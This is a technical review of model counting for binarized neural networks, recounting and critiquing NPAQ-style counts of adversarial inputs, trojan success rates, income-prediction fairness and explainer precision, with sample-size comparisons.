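Encoding a probability with denominator 2^m takes m new variables. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that no reduction of the same general kind can save more than about two variables per weighted bit. The (ε, δ) guarantee still holds, since the last step only divides the count by a known constant. However, the team tested the reduction only with exact counters and warned that extra variables were known to slow counters that use XOR constraints.

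### Weighted counts on binarized networks

Hashing-based weighted counting on BNNs came a year after NPAQ. In *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality*, Dudek, Fried and Meel (2020) ran their tool DeWeight on NPAQ's formulas, with ApproxMC as the counter.

DeWeight accepts any fraction p/q as a weight. It attaches one chain formula to x = 1, which allows p settings of the new variables, and another to x = 0, which allows q − p. For example, a weight of 2/3 needs one new variable, a, and one clause, "x or a". When x is 1, a can take either value, and when x is 0, a must be 1, so two of the three solutions have x = 1. DeWeight then divides the count by the product of the denominators.

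The 2015 method would have to round 2/3 to a fraction such as 3/4, and small errors multiply over many bits. Rounding 1/3 down to 1/4 makes the weight of an input with 66 zeros too small by a factor of (4/3)^66, or about 176 million. Dudek and colleagues report a worst-case error term of at least this size for the 2015 method, but for a typical input under these weights, with 44 ones and 22 zeros, the rounded weight is too small by a factor of only about three.

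They discarded 126 of the 1,056 formulas because these had no solutions, and gave each tool eight hours for each of the other 930.

| Probability that a bit is 1 | New variables per bit (DeWeight) | Solved by DeWeight | Solved by the 2015 method with rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3 for every bit | 1 | 622 | 489 |
| A random multiple of 0.1 for each bit | 2.44 on average | 394 | 108 |

For an image with 100 pixels, the new variables lengthen the average XOR constraint from 50 variables to 100 with the first set of weights and to about 172 with the second. The number of solver calls hardly rises, so most of the slowdown probably comes from individual calls being harder. Dudek and colleagues put the method's practical limits at about 100 input bits and weights with up to three decimal places, but apart from 2/3 and 1/3, every weight in these tests had at most one decimal place.

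The experiment shows that weighted counting is feasible for many of these formulas. It does not give realistic failure rates, because the weights were not based on the data. Making every pixel white with probability 2/3 still produces random noise, only brighter. For the 960 robustness formulas, the weighted count is the probability that a random image both falls inside the Hamming ball and is misclassified. To get a violation rate, an analyst would still have to divide that count by the total weight of the ball. No published hashing-based count for a BNN appears to use weights fitted to real data.

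### When features depend on each other

Fitted weights would still treat the bits as independent. If each pixel were white as often as it is in MNIST, a random image would be a speckled blur of all ten digits, because nothing would make neighbouring pixels form a stroke. Three independent bits also can't represent every distribution over the five race categories, because they have only three weights and such a distribution has four free probabilities.

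Attaching weights to constraints allows some dependence between variables, and Chakraborty and colleagues extended their reduction to weighted constraints. An analyst could, for example, halve an image's weight for every pair of neighbouring pixels that differ, which would favour connected shapes. A 10 by 10 image has 180 pairs of neighbouring pixels, so this takes 180 new variables, each required to be 1 when its pair differs. The weights of all images then no longer add up to 1, so finding their total requires a separate count.

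Another option is to add a circuit that generates the inputs from fair bits. A chain formula is a small circuit of this kind, and Chakraborty and colleagues relate it to earlier designs for switching circuits that produce chosen probabilities. The circuit turns r fair bits into a network input, and the counter projects onto those r bits. Dividing the count by 2^r gives the failure rate for the inputs the circuit produces. For example, to make x2 agree with x1 three times out of four, the circuit uses one fair bit as x1 and flips it to get x2 only when two other fair bits are both 1.

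A circuit for census records could sample marital status first and then sample the relationship with probabilities that depend on the status. This works well for a few dependencies, but a bit that depends on k others may need 2^k different probabilities. For images, the circuit could be a second binarized network trained to turn random bits into images of digits, which the encoder could translate in the same way as the first. If this network took 40 random bits, the average XOR constraint would contain only 20 variables, although the formula would have to include both networks. No published BNN count appears to use this approach.

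Other hashing-based counters handle dependent features without new variables. *Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT* (Chakraborty, Fremont and colleagues, 2014) introduced WeightMC, which lists the solutions in a cell and adds up their weights. Any program can supply the weights. WeightMC's running time grows in proportion to an upper bound on the "tilt", the ratio of the largest solution weight to the smallest. Dudek and colleagues ruled it out because their bound on the tilt was never below 2^66. That bound is far too high for the robustness formulas, since the tilt depends only on solutions. When each pixel's two values have weights 2/3 and 1/3, two images that each differ from the same reference in at most two pixels differ in weight by at most a factor of 16, so WeightMC might have worked there.

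WISH, a method by Stefano Ermon and others, uses an optimizing solver to find the heaviest solution in each cell, which is harder than finding any one solution. Its estimate is guaranteed only to within a factor of 16, and it solved none of the BNN formulas. *Gaussian Elimination meets Maximum Satisfiability* (Soos and Meel, 2021) added built-in support for XOR constraints to such a solver. The modified solver solved 6,120 of 9,628 test problems, up from 5,473, but the examples listed in the paper have at most 230 variables, while NPAQ's formulas have on the order of 100,000.

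All these methods need an explicit description of the distribution, but usually only samples are available, so an analyst has to fit a distribution to them. The (ε, δ) guarantee doesn't cover errors in that fit. If the fitted probabilities of events can be wrong by one percentage point, then when the computed failure rate is 0.1%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.1%.

### Whether a uniform count is worth having

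Baluta and colleagues count over all images partly because a test set covers only the distribution it came from. An attacker can choose inputs that no test set contains, and a distribution fitted to ordinary data would give those inputs almost no weight. A uniform count also requires no fitted model, so two analysts who count the same formula are estimating the same number. A count of zero means the failure rate is zero under any distribution over the same region.

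The argument against uniform weighting is that training on digits does not teach a network to label noise in any particular way. A uniform rate may therefore mostly reflect accidents of training, and a difference between two networks' rates may be unrelated to how they classify digits. A positive count is also little guide to the failure rate in use unless one knows how likely the most common inputs are, because a single frequent input can affect that rate more than trillions that never occur. Trojan success rates over all images often differ widely from those on test images.

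This objection is strong for trojan counts, where 96 pixels are free to vary, and much weaker for small Hamming balls, where every input is a slightly altered real image. Census queries fall in between, and excluding impossible records would make them more realistic without requiring a fitted distribution. But if an attacker can submit any bit pattern, the impossible records are also legitimate inputs to count.

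## Counting adversarial inputs in image classifiers

As far as Baluta and colleagues knew, NPAQ was the first method to count a network's adversarial inputs with a guaranteed limit on the error. They shrank the MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 10 by 10 and made every pixel black or white. They then trained four networks, drew 30 images at random from the test set, and used NPAQ to count the variants of each image that each network mislabels after two, three, four or five pixel flips. This produced 480 formulas, each with a limit of 24 hours on one processor core.

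The table gives the average number of adversarial inputs per image and their share of the variants considered. Where NPAQ timed out on some of the 30 images, the cell also gives the number of images it finished.

| Network (neurons per hidden layer) | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (100) | 76% | 561 (11.1%) | 26,631 (16.5%) | 685,415 (17.5%) | 16.8 million (22.3%) |
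| 2 (50, 20) | 79% | 789 (15.6%) | 35,156 (21.7%) | 928,964 (23.7%) | 21.0 million (27.9%) |
| 3 (100, 50) | 80% | 518 (10.3%) | 24,015 (14.9%) | 638,530 (16.3%) | 18.1 million (24.0%), 26 images |
| 4 (200, 100, 100) | 88% | 664 (13.1%) | 25,917 (16.0%), 29 images | 830,129 (21.2%), 26 images | 29.1 million (38.7%), 13 images |

### Checking the percentages

An image with 100 pixels has 100 variants with one flipped pixel, 4,950 with two, 161,700 with three, 3,921,225 with four and 75,287,520 with five. Including the unchanged image, there are 5,051 inputs within two flips, and 561 is 11.1% of that total, as shown in the table.

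The percentages in the other columns are correct only if each query covers exactly three, four or five flips. For example, network 1's 16,765,457 adversarial inputs are 22.3% of the 75,287,520 variants with exactly five flips. But the property that Baluta and colleagues define allows any number of flips up to the limit, which gives 79,375,496 variants when the limit is five. Either the program counted only variants at the exact distance, or the percentages use a denominator that is slightly too small. In the second case, 22.3% falls only to 21.1%, and the percentages for three and four flips change by even less in relative terms.

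Network 1's count grows about 30,000-fold from the first column to the last, but the set of variants grows about 15,000-fold, so the share of adversarial inputs only doubles. The share is therefore a better guide to a network's sensitivity than the count. With five flips, a changed label is also less clearly a mistake, because five pixels are a large part of a digit drawn on a 10 by 10 grid. A person might also read a 1 with a few extra white pixels at the top as a 7.

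### Which network has the fewest adversarial inputs?

Network 3 has a lower average than network 1 at up to two flips, at three and at four, although Baluta and colleagues claim that network 1 has the fewest adversarial inputs. Network 4 is also slightly below network 1 at three flips, although one of its images is missing there. Network 2 has the highest average in every column except the last, although they conclude that network 4, the most accurate, has the most adversarial inputs.

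Both mistakes appear in the June 2019 preprint, the conference paper from that November and Baluta's 2023 thesis, all of which give the same numbers and conclusions. The thesis corrects the lemma on joining encodings but not this passage.

Even the corrected order is uncertain, because the averages in each column differ by less than the factor of 3.24 needed for the guarantee to establish their order. The order in the first column, where NPAQ finished every image, may still be right for these 30 images, since random errors partly cancel in an average. The missing images and the choice of images probably cause more serious errors.

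### Images that ran out of time

NPAQ failed to finish 26 of the 480 formulas, 22 of them for network 4. At five flips it finished only 13 of that network's 30 images, so the 38.7% in the table describes the images that were easiest to count. (This assumes that the averages leave out unfinished runs, which Baluta and colleagues don't spell out.)

Network 4's average over all 30 images would be 16.8% if the 17 missing images had no adversarial inputs, and 73.4% if every variant of those images were adversarial. Network 1's 22.3% lies between these bounds, so the five-flip column doesn't show which of the two networks is more robust, even if every finished count is exact. Network 3's average could be anywhere from 20.8% to 34.2%, so it can't be ranked against network 1 either.

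The missing images probably had fewer adversarial inputs than the finished ones. Network 4's average jumps by 17.5 percentage points between four flips and five, while the other networks' averages rise by 4 to 8 points. The jump is probably because many images with low counts dropped out, which would make 38.7% too high.

Timeouts can also make an average too low. *BDD4BNN*, the study that compared NPAQ with exact counts, tests a network for full-size MNIST images on one image of each digit. For up to three flips, NPAQ finished eight of the ten images and found no adversarial inputs. The two it didn't finish were the only two that had any. Their exact counts were about 17 million and 55 million, out of 80 million variants each. The average share of adversarial variants is 0% over the finished runs and 8.9% over all ten images.

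A fairer comparison would use only the images for which counting finished on both networks, but the paper gives only averages, not results for individual images. Recounting is not straightforward either, because the formulas that Baluta, Shen and colleagues describe in *NPAQ Benchmarks* cover only the first three networks and distances of up to three flips.

### Does adversarial training reduce the count?

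Adversarial training adds deliberately misleading images, with their correct labels, to the training data so that the network learns to resist them. Earlier work had suggested that this training might make binarized networks less robust, and Baluta and colleagues tested that possibility by counting adversarial inputs.

They created the misleading images with the fast gradient sign method, which estimates how each pixel affects the network's error and changes pixels to increase that error. They flipped at most two pixels per image. The first defence generated all these images in advance and retrained the network on them and the original data. The second generated new ones during retraining and replaced half of every batch with them. Baluta and colleagues saved each network after one and after five epochs of retraining. Four networks, two defences, two stages and the same 30 images gave another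 480 formulas, all for up to two flips, and NPAQ finished every one.

| Network | No defence | First defence, 1 epoch | First defence, 5 epochs | Second defence, 1 epoch | Second defence, 5 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 561 | 942 | 776 | 615 | 960 |
| 2 | 789 | 1,063 | 1,249 | 664 | 932 |
| 3 | 518 | 639 | 431 | 961 | 804 |
| 4 | 664 | 607 | 890 | 549 | 619 |

The undefended network has fewer adversarial inputs in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The defended networks average 794 adversarial inputs per image, 25% more than the undefended networks' 633. The effect of a defence ranges from a 17% reduction in the count to an 86% increase. One defence reduced the count in two of its eight comparisons and the other in three, and Baluta and colleagues see no significant difference between them.

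These results are good evidence that neither defence brought a large, reliable improvement to these networks, but much weaker evidence that the defences do harm. If each comparison were a coin toss, the undefended networks would do better in at least 11 of the 16 about 10% of the time. The comparisons also aren't independent, since each undefended network appears in four of them and all 16 use the same 30 images.

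The number of adversarial inputs also varies widely between stages of training. Under the second defence, network 1's count rose from 615 after one epoch to 960 after five. Under the first, network 3's count fell from 639 to 431. These changes are comparable to most of the differences between defended and undefended networks. Training each network several times from different random starting points would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

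The experiment also does not control for the effect of retraining. Most of the defended networks became more accurate on ordinary images (network 1 rose from 76% to between 82% and 84%), and extra training on ordinary images alone might also have changed the counts. Baluta and colleagues suggest that such counts could help refute the claim that binarized networks are inherently more robust than other networks, but this experiment compares binarized networks only with each other.

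### What a count adds for a single image

*BDD4BNN* reports exact counts for individual images, which show differences between images that can't be seen in NPAQ's averages. One of its networks takes 10 by 10 images and has hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, like NPAQ's network 2. The counts below include every variant that the network doesn't label as the correct digit, even when it also mislabels the original image.

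| Digit in the image | Original labelled correctly | Adversarial within 2 flips (of 5,051) | Adversarial within 3 flips (of 166,751) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | yes | 0 | 18 |
| 1 | no | 5,051 | 166,726 |
| 2 | yes | 858 | 33,813 |
| 3 | no | 2,014 | 75,068 |
| 4 | no | 3,765 | 79,495 |
| 5 | no | 4,758 | 149,936 |
| 6 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | no | 2,173 | 48,649 |
| 8 | no | 3,024 | 58,024 |
| 9 | yes | 963 | 31,990 |

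A yes-or-no check for up to three flips would pass the 6 and fail the other nine images. The network labels the original 0 and 2 correctly, and both would fail the check, but the 0 has 18 adversarial variants and the 2 has 33,813. Finding an adversarial variant by choosing at random would take over 9,000 attempts on average for the 0 and about five for the 2.

The difference matters most for accidental errors, such as sensor noise. It matters less if an attacker can inspect the network, because the attacker can use a SAT solver to search for adversarial inputs directly and may find one of the 18 quickly.

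Counts also allow a less strict definition of robustness. *BDD4BNN* finds the largest number of flips at which the share of adversarial inputs does not exceed a chosen limit. For the same image of a 0 and a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, this number is one if the limit is zero and four if the limit is 3%. A yes-or-no check would fail this image at two flips, although at least 97% of its variants within four flips keep the right label.

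The 126 formulas that Dudek and colleagues discarded for having no solutions give a rough idea of how often NPAQ found an image with no adversarial inputs, which its averages don't show. At most six of the 126 can be trojan or fairness formulas, since NPAQ reported a count above zero for all the other formulas of those two types. At least 120 of the 960 robustness formulas, or one in eight, must therefore describe an image with no adversarial inputs at the distance tested.

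### What 30 images can say about a network

Describing a whole network requires generalizing from 30 images to all the images it might receive, and the (ε, δ) guarantee doesn't cover that step.

Across the images in the table above, shares within two flips range from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. The standard deviation must be smaller for a network that averages 11%, because most of its images must have low shares. If it is about 22 points, which is the same fraction of the largest possible value for that average as in the table, the standard error of an average over 30 images is 4 points. Network 1's true average for up to two flips could then easily be anywhere from 3% to 19%, a range that includes all four networks' averages (10.3% to 15.6%).

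Comparing networks on the same images gives a more precise answer than this suggests, because an image that is difficult for one network is often difficult for another. An analyst would calculate the difference between the networks' counts for each image and check how much those differences vary, which again requires the count for each image.

Images that the network already misclassifies are another complication, because including them makes the average share of adversarial inputs reflect ordinary accuracy more than sensitivity to small changes. Six of the ten images in the table above are misclassified, and they account for 92% of the adversarial inputs within two flips. The average share is 44.8% over all ten images but only 9.0% over the four that the network labels correctly.

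Baluta and colleagues describe their 30 images only as randomly sampled from the test set. A network with 76% accuracy would on average mislabel about seven of them before any pixel changes, and a network with 88% accuracy about four. These images could inflate the averages if the formulas compare each variant's label with the correct digit, but not if they compare it with the network's own label for the original. Reporting results separately for correctly labeled and mislabeled images would avoid the problem.

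Studies that only check whether an adversarial input exists often use larger samples. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports tests on 500 images that the network had labelled correctly. If every query finished, 500 such images would give the share of non-robust images to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 30 images, the margin can be as wide as 18 points, and even if none of the 30 had an adversarial input, up to a tenth of all images still could.

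In the same computing time, NPAQ's study could have covered many more images at short distances. The 26 unfinished runs alone used 624 hours of processor time and produced no counts. Queries for up to two flips all finished, and each image has only 5,051 variants in that range, so a program could test every one directly.

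## Counting trojan successes, biased decisions and wrong explanations

Researchers have counted the misclassified variants of a single image, and also failures over much larger sets of inputs, such as every image that contains a trojan trigger or every record that matches an explainer's rule.

### Trojan attacks on digit classifiers

An attacker can plant a trojan by retraining a network to give a target label when a trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. An existing attack on ordinary networks builds its trigger around the neurons with the largest incoming weights. That doesn't work on a BNN, whose weights are all the same size, so Baluta and colleagues picked hidden neurons at random and searched for a trigger that maximizes their outputs. They then retrained the network on images with the trigger, all labeled with the target label, and on ordinary images with their correct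 labels.

The trojan experiment used the four architectures from the robustness study and five target labels (0, 1, 4, 5 and 9), which made 20 networks, each saved after 1, 10 and 30 epochs. Each of the 60 resulting formulas describes which of the 2^96 images containing the trigger get the target label. NPAQ finished 55 of the formulas within 24 hours. The other five all came from the largest architecture, network 4.

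Researchers usually judge such an attack by adding the trigger to test images and measuring the share that the network then gives the target label. The table compares this share with NPAQ's estimates for five of the 20 networks.

| Network and target label | All triggered images: epochs 1, 10, 30 | Triggered test images: epochs 1, 10, 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, label 1 | 43.0%, 70.3%, 43.0% | 43.5%, 74.2%, 67.6% |
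| 1, label 9 | 2.3%, 12.1%, 0.2% | 53.7%, 61.9%, 77.7% |
| 2, label 5 | 28.9%, 12.7%, 9.4% | 26.7%, 50.2%, 54.9% |
| 3, label 9 | 6.8%, 3.3%, 1.2% | 26.5%, 29.1%, 46.5% |
| 4, label 5 | 19.9%, 13.7%, 25.4% | 8.8%, 8.4%, 12.0% |

The share is lower over all triggered images than over test images in 51 of the 55 cases. The two measures often change in opposite directions. Between epochs 10 and 30, success on test images rose in 14 of the 19 networks with both counts, while the share over all triggered images fell in 14 of the 19.

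An attacker who wants the most effective version of a network therefore has to decide which measure to use. Baluta and colleagues found that the best epoch is the same under both measures for only 10 of the 20 networks. One of those matches is automatic, because NPAQ finished only one of that network's three counts. Unrelated measures would still match for about six networks, given how often each epoch is best under each measure.

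The guarantee confirms that the epoch with the best test result has a lower count than the epoch with the best NPAQ estimate in only three of the ten disagreements. In the other seven, the two estimates differ by less than a factor of 3.24, which is too little to confirm their order. Most of these seven orderings are probably right too, since ApproxMC's errors are usually much smaller than the guarantee allows.

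### Failed attacks or noise?

Baluta and colleagues conclude that an attack chosen for its test results will fail on most triggered inputs from outside the test distribution. The counts support this in a narrow sense. The estimate is below one half in 54 of the 55 cases, so retraining rarely taught a network the general rule that these four pixels mean the target label.

Nearly all of the 2^96 images are noise, and the results suggest that the counts mostly reflect how a network labels noise. Every image gets exactly one of ten labels, so the average label gets 10% of the images. In 32 of the 55 cases, the target label got less than 10%.

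The differences between target labels support the same conclusion. For networks with target 9, the counts that finished show the attack succeeding on an average of 3% of all triggered images, compared with 50% of triggered test images. For target 5, the averages are 20% and 44%. The attacks with target 9 worked slightly better on digits but far worse on noise, perhaps because these networks seldom label noise as a 9 whether or not it contains the trigger.

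Network 4 with target 5 is an even clearer example. At most 12% of triggered test images got the target label, about what an untampered network would produce, since roughly a tenth of MNIST test images show a 5. Yet the count at epoch 30 was 25%, higher than most counts for attacks that worked well on digits.

A control count would help separate the effect of the attack from the network's existing behavior. In the three-input example, only comparison with the original network showed the attack's effect. The published MNIST results include no count from before the attack. An analyst could get a control count by counting the same triggered images on the network before retraining, or by keeping the retrained network and changing the trigger's pixels.

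It would also help to count only images close to real digits. A formula could fix the trigger and allow only a few flips among the remaining pixels of a real digit, which would test whether the attack survives smudges and unusual handwriting. The published counts can't show this because such images are a negligible part of the 2^96 possible triggered images. A low count also doesn't protect a system whose attacker can submit any image, since even the lowest estimate, 0.15%, leaves about 10^26 triggered images with the target label.

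### How often one attribute changes an income prediction

Baluta and colleagues studied fairness in networks that predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The records have 14 attributes, such as age, education, occupation and working hours. The researchers grouped the five numerical attributes into ranges and encoded all 14 in 66 bits. They wrote three formulas for each combination of four networks and three attributes, and NPAQ finished all 36.

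The table gives the share of pairs of otherwise identical people who get different predictions. This share is the sum of the estimates for the two directions, shown in brackets with the paper's "greater than" column first and its "less than" column second.

| Network (neurons per hidden layer) | Married to divorced | Female to male | White to Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (100) | 10.78% (0.00, 10.78) | 11.20% (9.13, 2.07) | 14.73% (5.57, 9.16) |
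| 2 (50, 20) | 24.16% (4.09, 20.07) | 25.27% (18.69, 6.58) | 22.97% (14.34, 8.63) |
| 3 (100, 50) | 26.30% (4.37, 21.93) | 21.45% (9.34, 12.11) | 24.82% (6.24, 18.58) |
| 4 (200, 100, 100) | 17.56% (3.81, 13.75) | 16.03% (5.84, 10.19) | 16.19% (5.84, 10.35) |

On average, 19% of predictions change, so the 12 "fairness scores" (the shares of unchanged predictions) average 81%. Baluta and colleagues conclude from this that most of their networks score below 81%, but only networks 2 and 3 do.

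The choice of network matters more than the choice of attribute. The averages for marital status, gender and race are all between 18% and 20%, while the averages for the four networks range from 12% to 24%. (The guarantee can't confirm the differences between networks, since no two entries in the table differ by more than a factor of 2.5.)

One likely reason the three attributes look so similar is that a BNN has no zero weights. An ordinary network can learn a weight near zero for gender, which nearly removes its effect. In a BNN, each input bit adds or subtracts the same amount in every first-layer neuron. Changing a bit leaves the output unchanged only if the sums stay on the same side of their thresholds or later layers cancel the change.

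The study doesn't report the same count for an attribute that nobody considers sensitive, such as a range of working hours. If changing that attribute also altered 19% of predictions, the results would show that these networks respond to almost any change in input, not that they depend especially on gender or race.

### Which way the bias goes

The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the marital-status bias. For gender and race, the text treats the "greater than" column as the share of pairs in which the change raises the predicted income. For marital status, it says that changing "married" to "divorced" raises the prediction in all four networks, although the "less than" column is larger in all four. Baluta repeats the contradiction in the 2023 thesis.

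The published version defines the first of the two directional formulas as a higher prediction for the second person, which fits the text on gender and race. Another table in the same paper helps to check this reading. For each of the three attributes, it gives the number of pairs for which network 2's prediction changes from low to high income.

Dividing each of these counts by its percentage gives the number of pairs in the query. Multiplying that by the number of values the attribute can take (seven for marital status, two for gender and five for race) should give the total number of valid records, which is the same for all three attributes. With the "greater than" percentages, the three totals agree to within about 1%. With the "less than" percentages, they differ by up to a factor of 14.

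The "greater than" column therefore almost certainly contains the changes from low to high income for marital status as well. The paper's sentence about marital status is probably wrong, and changing "married" to "divorced" probably lowers the predicted income more often than it raises it. The sentence would be right if the query listed the two statuses in the opposite order from the table's heading.

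### What a one-attribute count measures

These counts use a strict version of individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat people alike if they are similar with respect to the task. Khedr and Shoukry's *CertiFair* attributes that definition to a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and others. Baluta and colleagues note that a less strict formula could also allow small differences in the other attributes.

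Group measures of fairness compare outcomes between populations, such as the shares of women and men who get a high-income prediction. The two kinds of measure can disagree because opposite changes cancel in a group average. For network 3, changing "female" to "male" alters 21% of predictions, 9.34% in one direction and 12.11% in the other. If women and men had the same uniform mix of other attributes, their shares of high-income predictions would differ by only about 3 percentage points, so a group measure would make the network look nearly fair.

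The reverse can happen when other attributes carry information about the sensitive one. For example, a gender query on the census data keeps the "relationship" attribute ("husband" or "wife") fixed. A network that ignored the gender bit but favoured husbands over wives would have a gender count of zero, although it would treat real men and women differently. The same is true of a network that relies on occupation, if men and women tend to have different jobs.

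An analyst can include some of these effects by changing several attributes together, such as "male" and "husband" to "female" and "wife". Choosing which attributes to change requires knowledge about society that the counter doesn't provide. For example, a person who divorces may also move house or work different hours, and those changes might affect income too.

Two later studies measure one-attribute fairness without hashing. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) describes a way to build BNNs that satisfy stated requirements. It scores a network's fairness by changing the sex or race of each person in the census test set and finding the share of predictions that stay the same. In one case, this share rose from 92.92% to 100%. The score is based on realistic people, but it does not guarantee the same result for anyone outside the test set. NPAQ's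 count covers every valid combination of attributes, though most of these may never occur.

*FairQuant* (2024) applies a similar idea to ordinary networks. It reports the percentages of inputs that its method proves fair, proves unfair and leaves undecided. These percentages give a range that is certain to contain the true unfair share, though the range is wide if many inputs remain undecided.

### Checking an explainer's rules

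An explainer is a program that gives reasons for a model's individual predictions. ANCHOR, a widely known explainer, treats the model as a black box and produces a rule that is supposed to be enough for the prediction. For a married white man in sales whom a network places in the high-income group, the rule might be "white and male". ANCHOR also reports the rule's precision, the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction, which it estimates from samples.

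In the original three-input network, the rule "x3 = 1, so the output is 1" has a precision of 75%, because it holds for 011, 101 and 111 but not for 001. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), used ApproxMC to do the same calculation for networks too large to check by hand. They joined the formula for a BNN with one for the rule and one for the valid inputs, then computed

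precision = (matching inputs with the same prediction) / (all matching inputs).

They trained BNNs on the census records, loans from the website Lending Club, and records of people released from North Carolina prisons, where the task is to predict reoffending. The networks had three hidden blocks with about 25 neurons per layer, and their formulas had between 21,000 and 75,000 variables. Accuracy was 82%, 83% and 63% respectively, similar to that of a standard method based on decision trees.

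ANCHOR explained 300 predictions for each dataset, and the precision it reported averaged more than 99%. The table shows the average gap between the reported precision and the precision obtained by counting, first over all inputs that match the rule and then over those that also differ from the explained input in at most half of the features outside the rule.

| Dataset | Average gap, all matching inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
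| --- | --- | --- |
| Census income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Reoffending | 0.25 | 0.21 |

By this measure, a typical rule for the census data holds for about 65% of the inputs it covers, not 99%. The rules are more reliable near the explained input, but for two of the datasets they still fail for about one in five nearby inputs.

The guarantee alone doesn't establish these gaps. Narodytska and colleagues used ε = 0.8 for both counts, so the ratio of the counts is guaranteed only to within a factor of 3.24, and an estimate of 65% is compatible with a true precision of 99%. They relied instead on earlier tests in which ApproxMC's average error was about 4%. That error is small compared with the gap of 0.34, but it could account for a noticeable part of the 0.08 gap for loans.

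Counting the exceptions would have given a stronger result. Without the restriction to nearby inputs, the exact number of matching inputs is easy to calculate from the number of values each feature can take. If 35% of them were estimated to be exceptions, the true share would be at least 19% under the guarantee, far above the 1% that ANCHOR's figures imply.

Part of the gap may also come from the choice of inputs. The counts weight every combination of feature values equally, while ANCHOR's estimate depends on how it samples variations of an input. A rule could hold for 99% of realistic people and 65% of all possible records, and both figures would be correct. The gaps are smaller near the explained input, which fits this interpretation because inputs there are probably more realistic on average. Still, a user who takes "99%" to mean that a rule nearly always holds would be badly misled about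 the full set of inputs.

### Using counts to shorten explanations

Counting can also help construct explanations. A rule with no exceptions is safest, but it often has to mention many features. For the input 111 in the three-input network, fixing x1 and x3 guarantees the output 1. If a precision of 75% is acceptable, fixing x3 alone is enough.

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) presents an algorithm that automates this trade-off. The algorithm starts from a rule without exceptions and tries removing one feature at a time. Each time, it estimates how many matching inputs still get the same label, and it drops the feature if their share is at or above a threshold. One explanation needs many counts, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of features to keep the overall error probability at most δ.

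The result is a rule from which no single feature can be removed, but it isn't always the shortest rule. In an example with a small decision tree, removing features in one order leaves two features, while another order leaves one. This happens because removing a feature can raise the precision as well as lower it, so two features may be removable together even when neither is removable alone.

Izza and colleagues tested the method on seven BNNs that each distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 0 and 8. They set the threshold at 99% and chose counting over random sampling for high precision. Each network had 100 test explanations. The table shows three of the seven pairs.

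| Digits | Pixels in a rule without exceptions | Pixels at the 99% threshold | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 345 s |
| 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 28 s |
| 4 and 9 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 88 s |

The shorter rules contain roughly one third to two thirds as many pixels, but they take much longer to find than a rule without exceptions, which takes about half a second. Eleven of the 100 explanations for the digits 0 and 8 exceeded the time limits of two minutes per count and ten minutes overall.

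At ε = 0.8, an estimate of 99% guarantees only that the true share is at least 55%, so here too it would be better to count the exceptions. The shares are also computed over all settings of the free pixels, so if a rule fixes only ten pixels, most of the images it covers are noise. The rule may therefore be a poor guide to which pixels matter in real digits.

Baluta and colleagues released their trojan and fairness formulas as benchmarks, and most later work on these formulas has used them to test counters. Yang and colleagues mention trojans and fairness as uses for model counting but did not test their 2025 counter on either. No published study appears to have repeated the trojan or income counts with the newer counters, although these need less computation to reach high confidence, which would make it practical to add the missing controls.

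## When sampling or exact methods answer the same question

An analyst can estimate a violation rate without writing a formula by running the network on random inputs and counting the failures. Baluta and colleagues rejected this approach when they designed NPAQ, because sampling gives a sound estimate only when failures are common enough, but failures were that common in nearly all the results they later published.

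### The argument against sampling

As shown earlier, no polynomial-time randomized method, including sampling, can approximate every BNN count well unless NP = RP. Suppose a network outputs 1 exactly on the solutions of a CNF formula with n variables. An estimate within a factor of 1.8 must be zero if the formula has no solutions and positive otherwise, so it would determine whether the formula is satisfiable. If the formula has only one solution, a sampler needs about 2^n attempts to find it.

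This result is about the worst-case network, and hashing has a bad worst case too. The theory therefore doesn't show which method is better for the networks people train in practice.

Baluta and colleagues also point out that comparing the output distributions of two networks can take on the order of √(2^x) samples, where x is the number of input bits. That bound applies when the tester sees only separate samples from each distribution. An analyst who wants to know how often two networks disagree can run both on the same random inputs and estimate the rate by ordinary sampling.

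The practical objection to sampling is that rare failures take too many samples to measure. This is correct, but it leaves open how rare the failures have to be.

### How many samples the same guarantee takes

Let p be the true violation rate and q the share of failures among N random inputs. The Chernoff bounds limit how far q is likely to be from p. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, use them in this form:

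- Pr[q ≤ p − η] ≤ e^(−Nη²/2p)
- Pr[q ≥ p + η] ≤ e^(−Nη²/3p)

By default, NPAQ guarantees an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of p with probability at least 0.8. An estimate is too low if it falls below p/1.8, which is η = 4p/9 less than p. The first bound then becomes e^(−8Np/81), which is at most 0.1 when N is at least (81/8)·ln(10)/p, or about 23.3/p. An estimate is too high if it exceeds 1.8p, and by the second bound the probability of this is at most 0.1 when N is at least 10.8/p. So about 23.3/p samples are enough for both.

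| Query | Violation rate | Samples needed | Inputs in the query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network 1, up to two flips (average) | 11.1% | 210 | 5,051 |
| Lowest non-zero share in the income study | 2.07% | 1,130 | about 10^19 pairs |
| Lowest trojan rate | 0.15% | 15,500 | 8 × 10^28 |
| Image of a 0 with 18 adversarial variants | 0.011% | 216,000 | 166,751 |
| A hypothetical very rare failure | 2^−40 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^28 |

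These numbers are cautious. When p is small, a direct calculation with the Poisson distribution shows that about 6/p samples would do.

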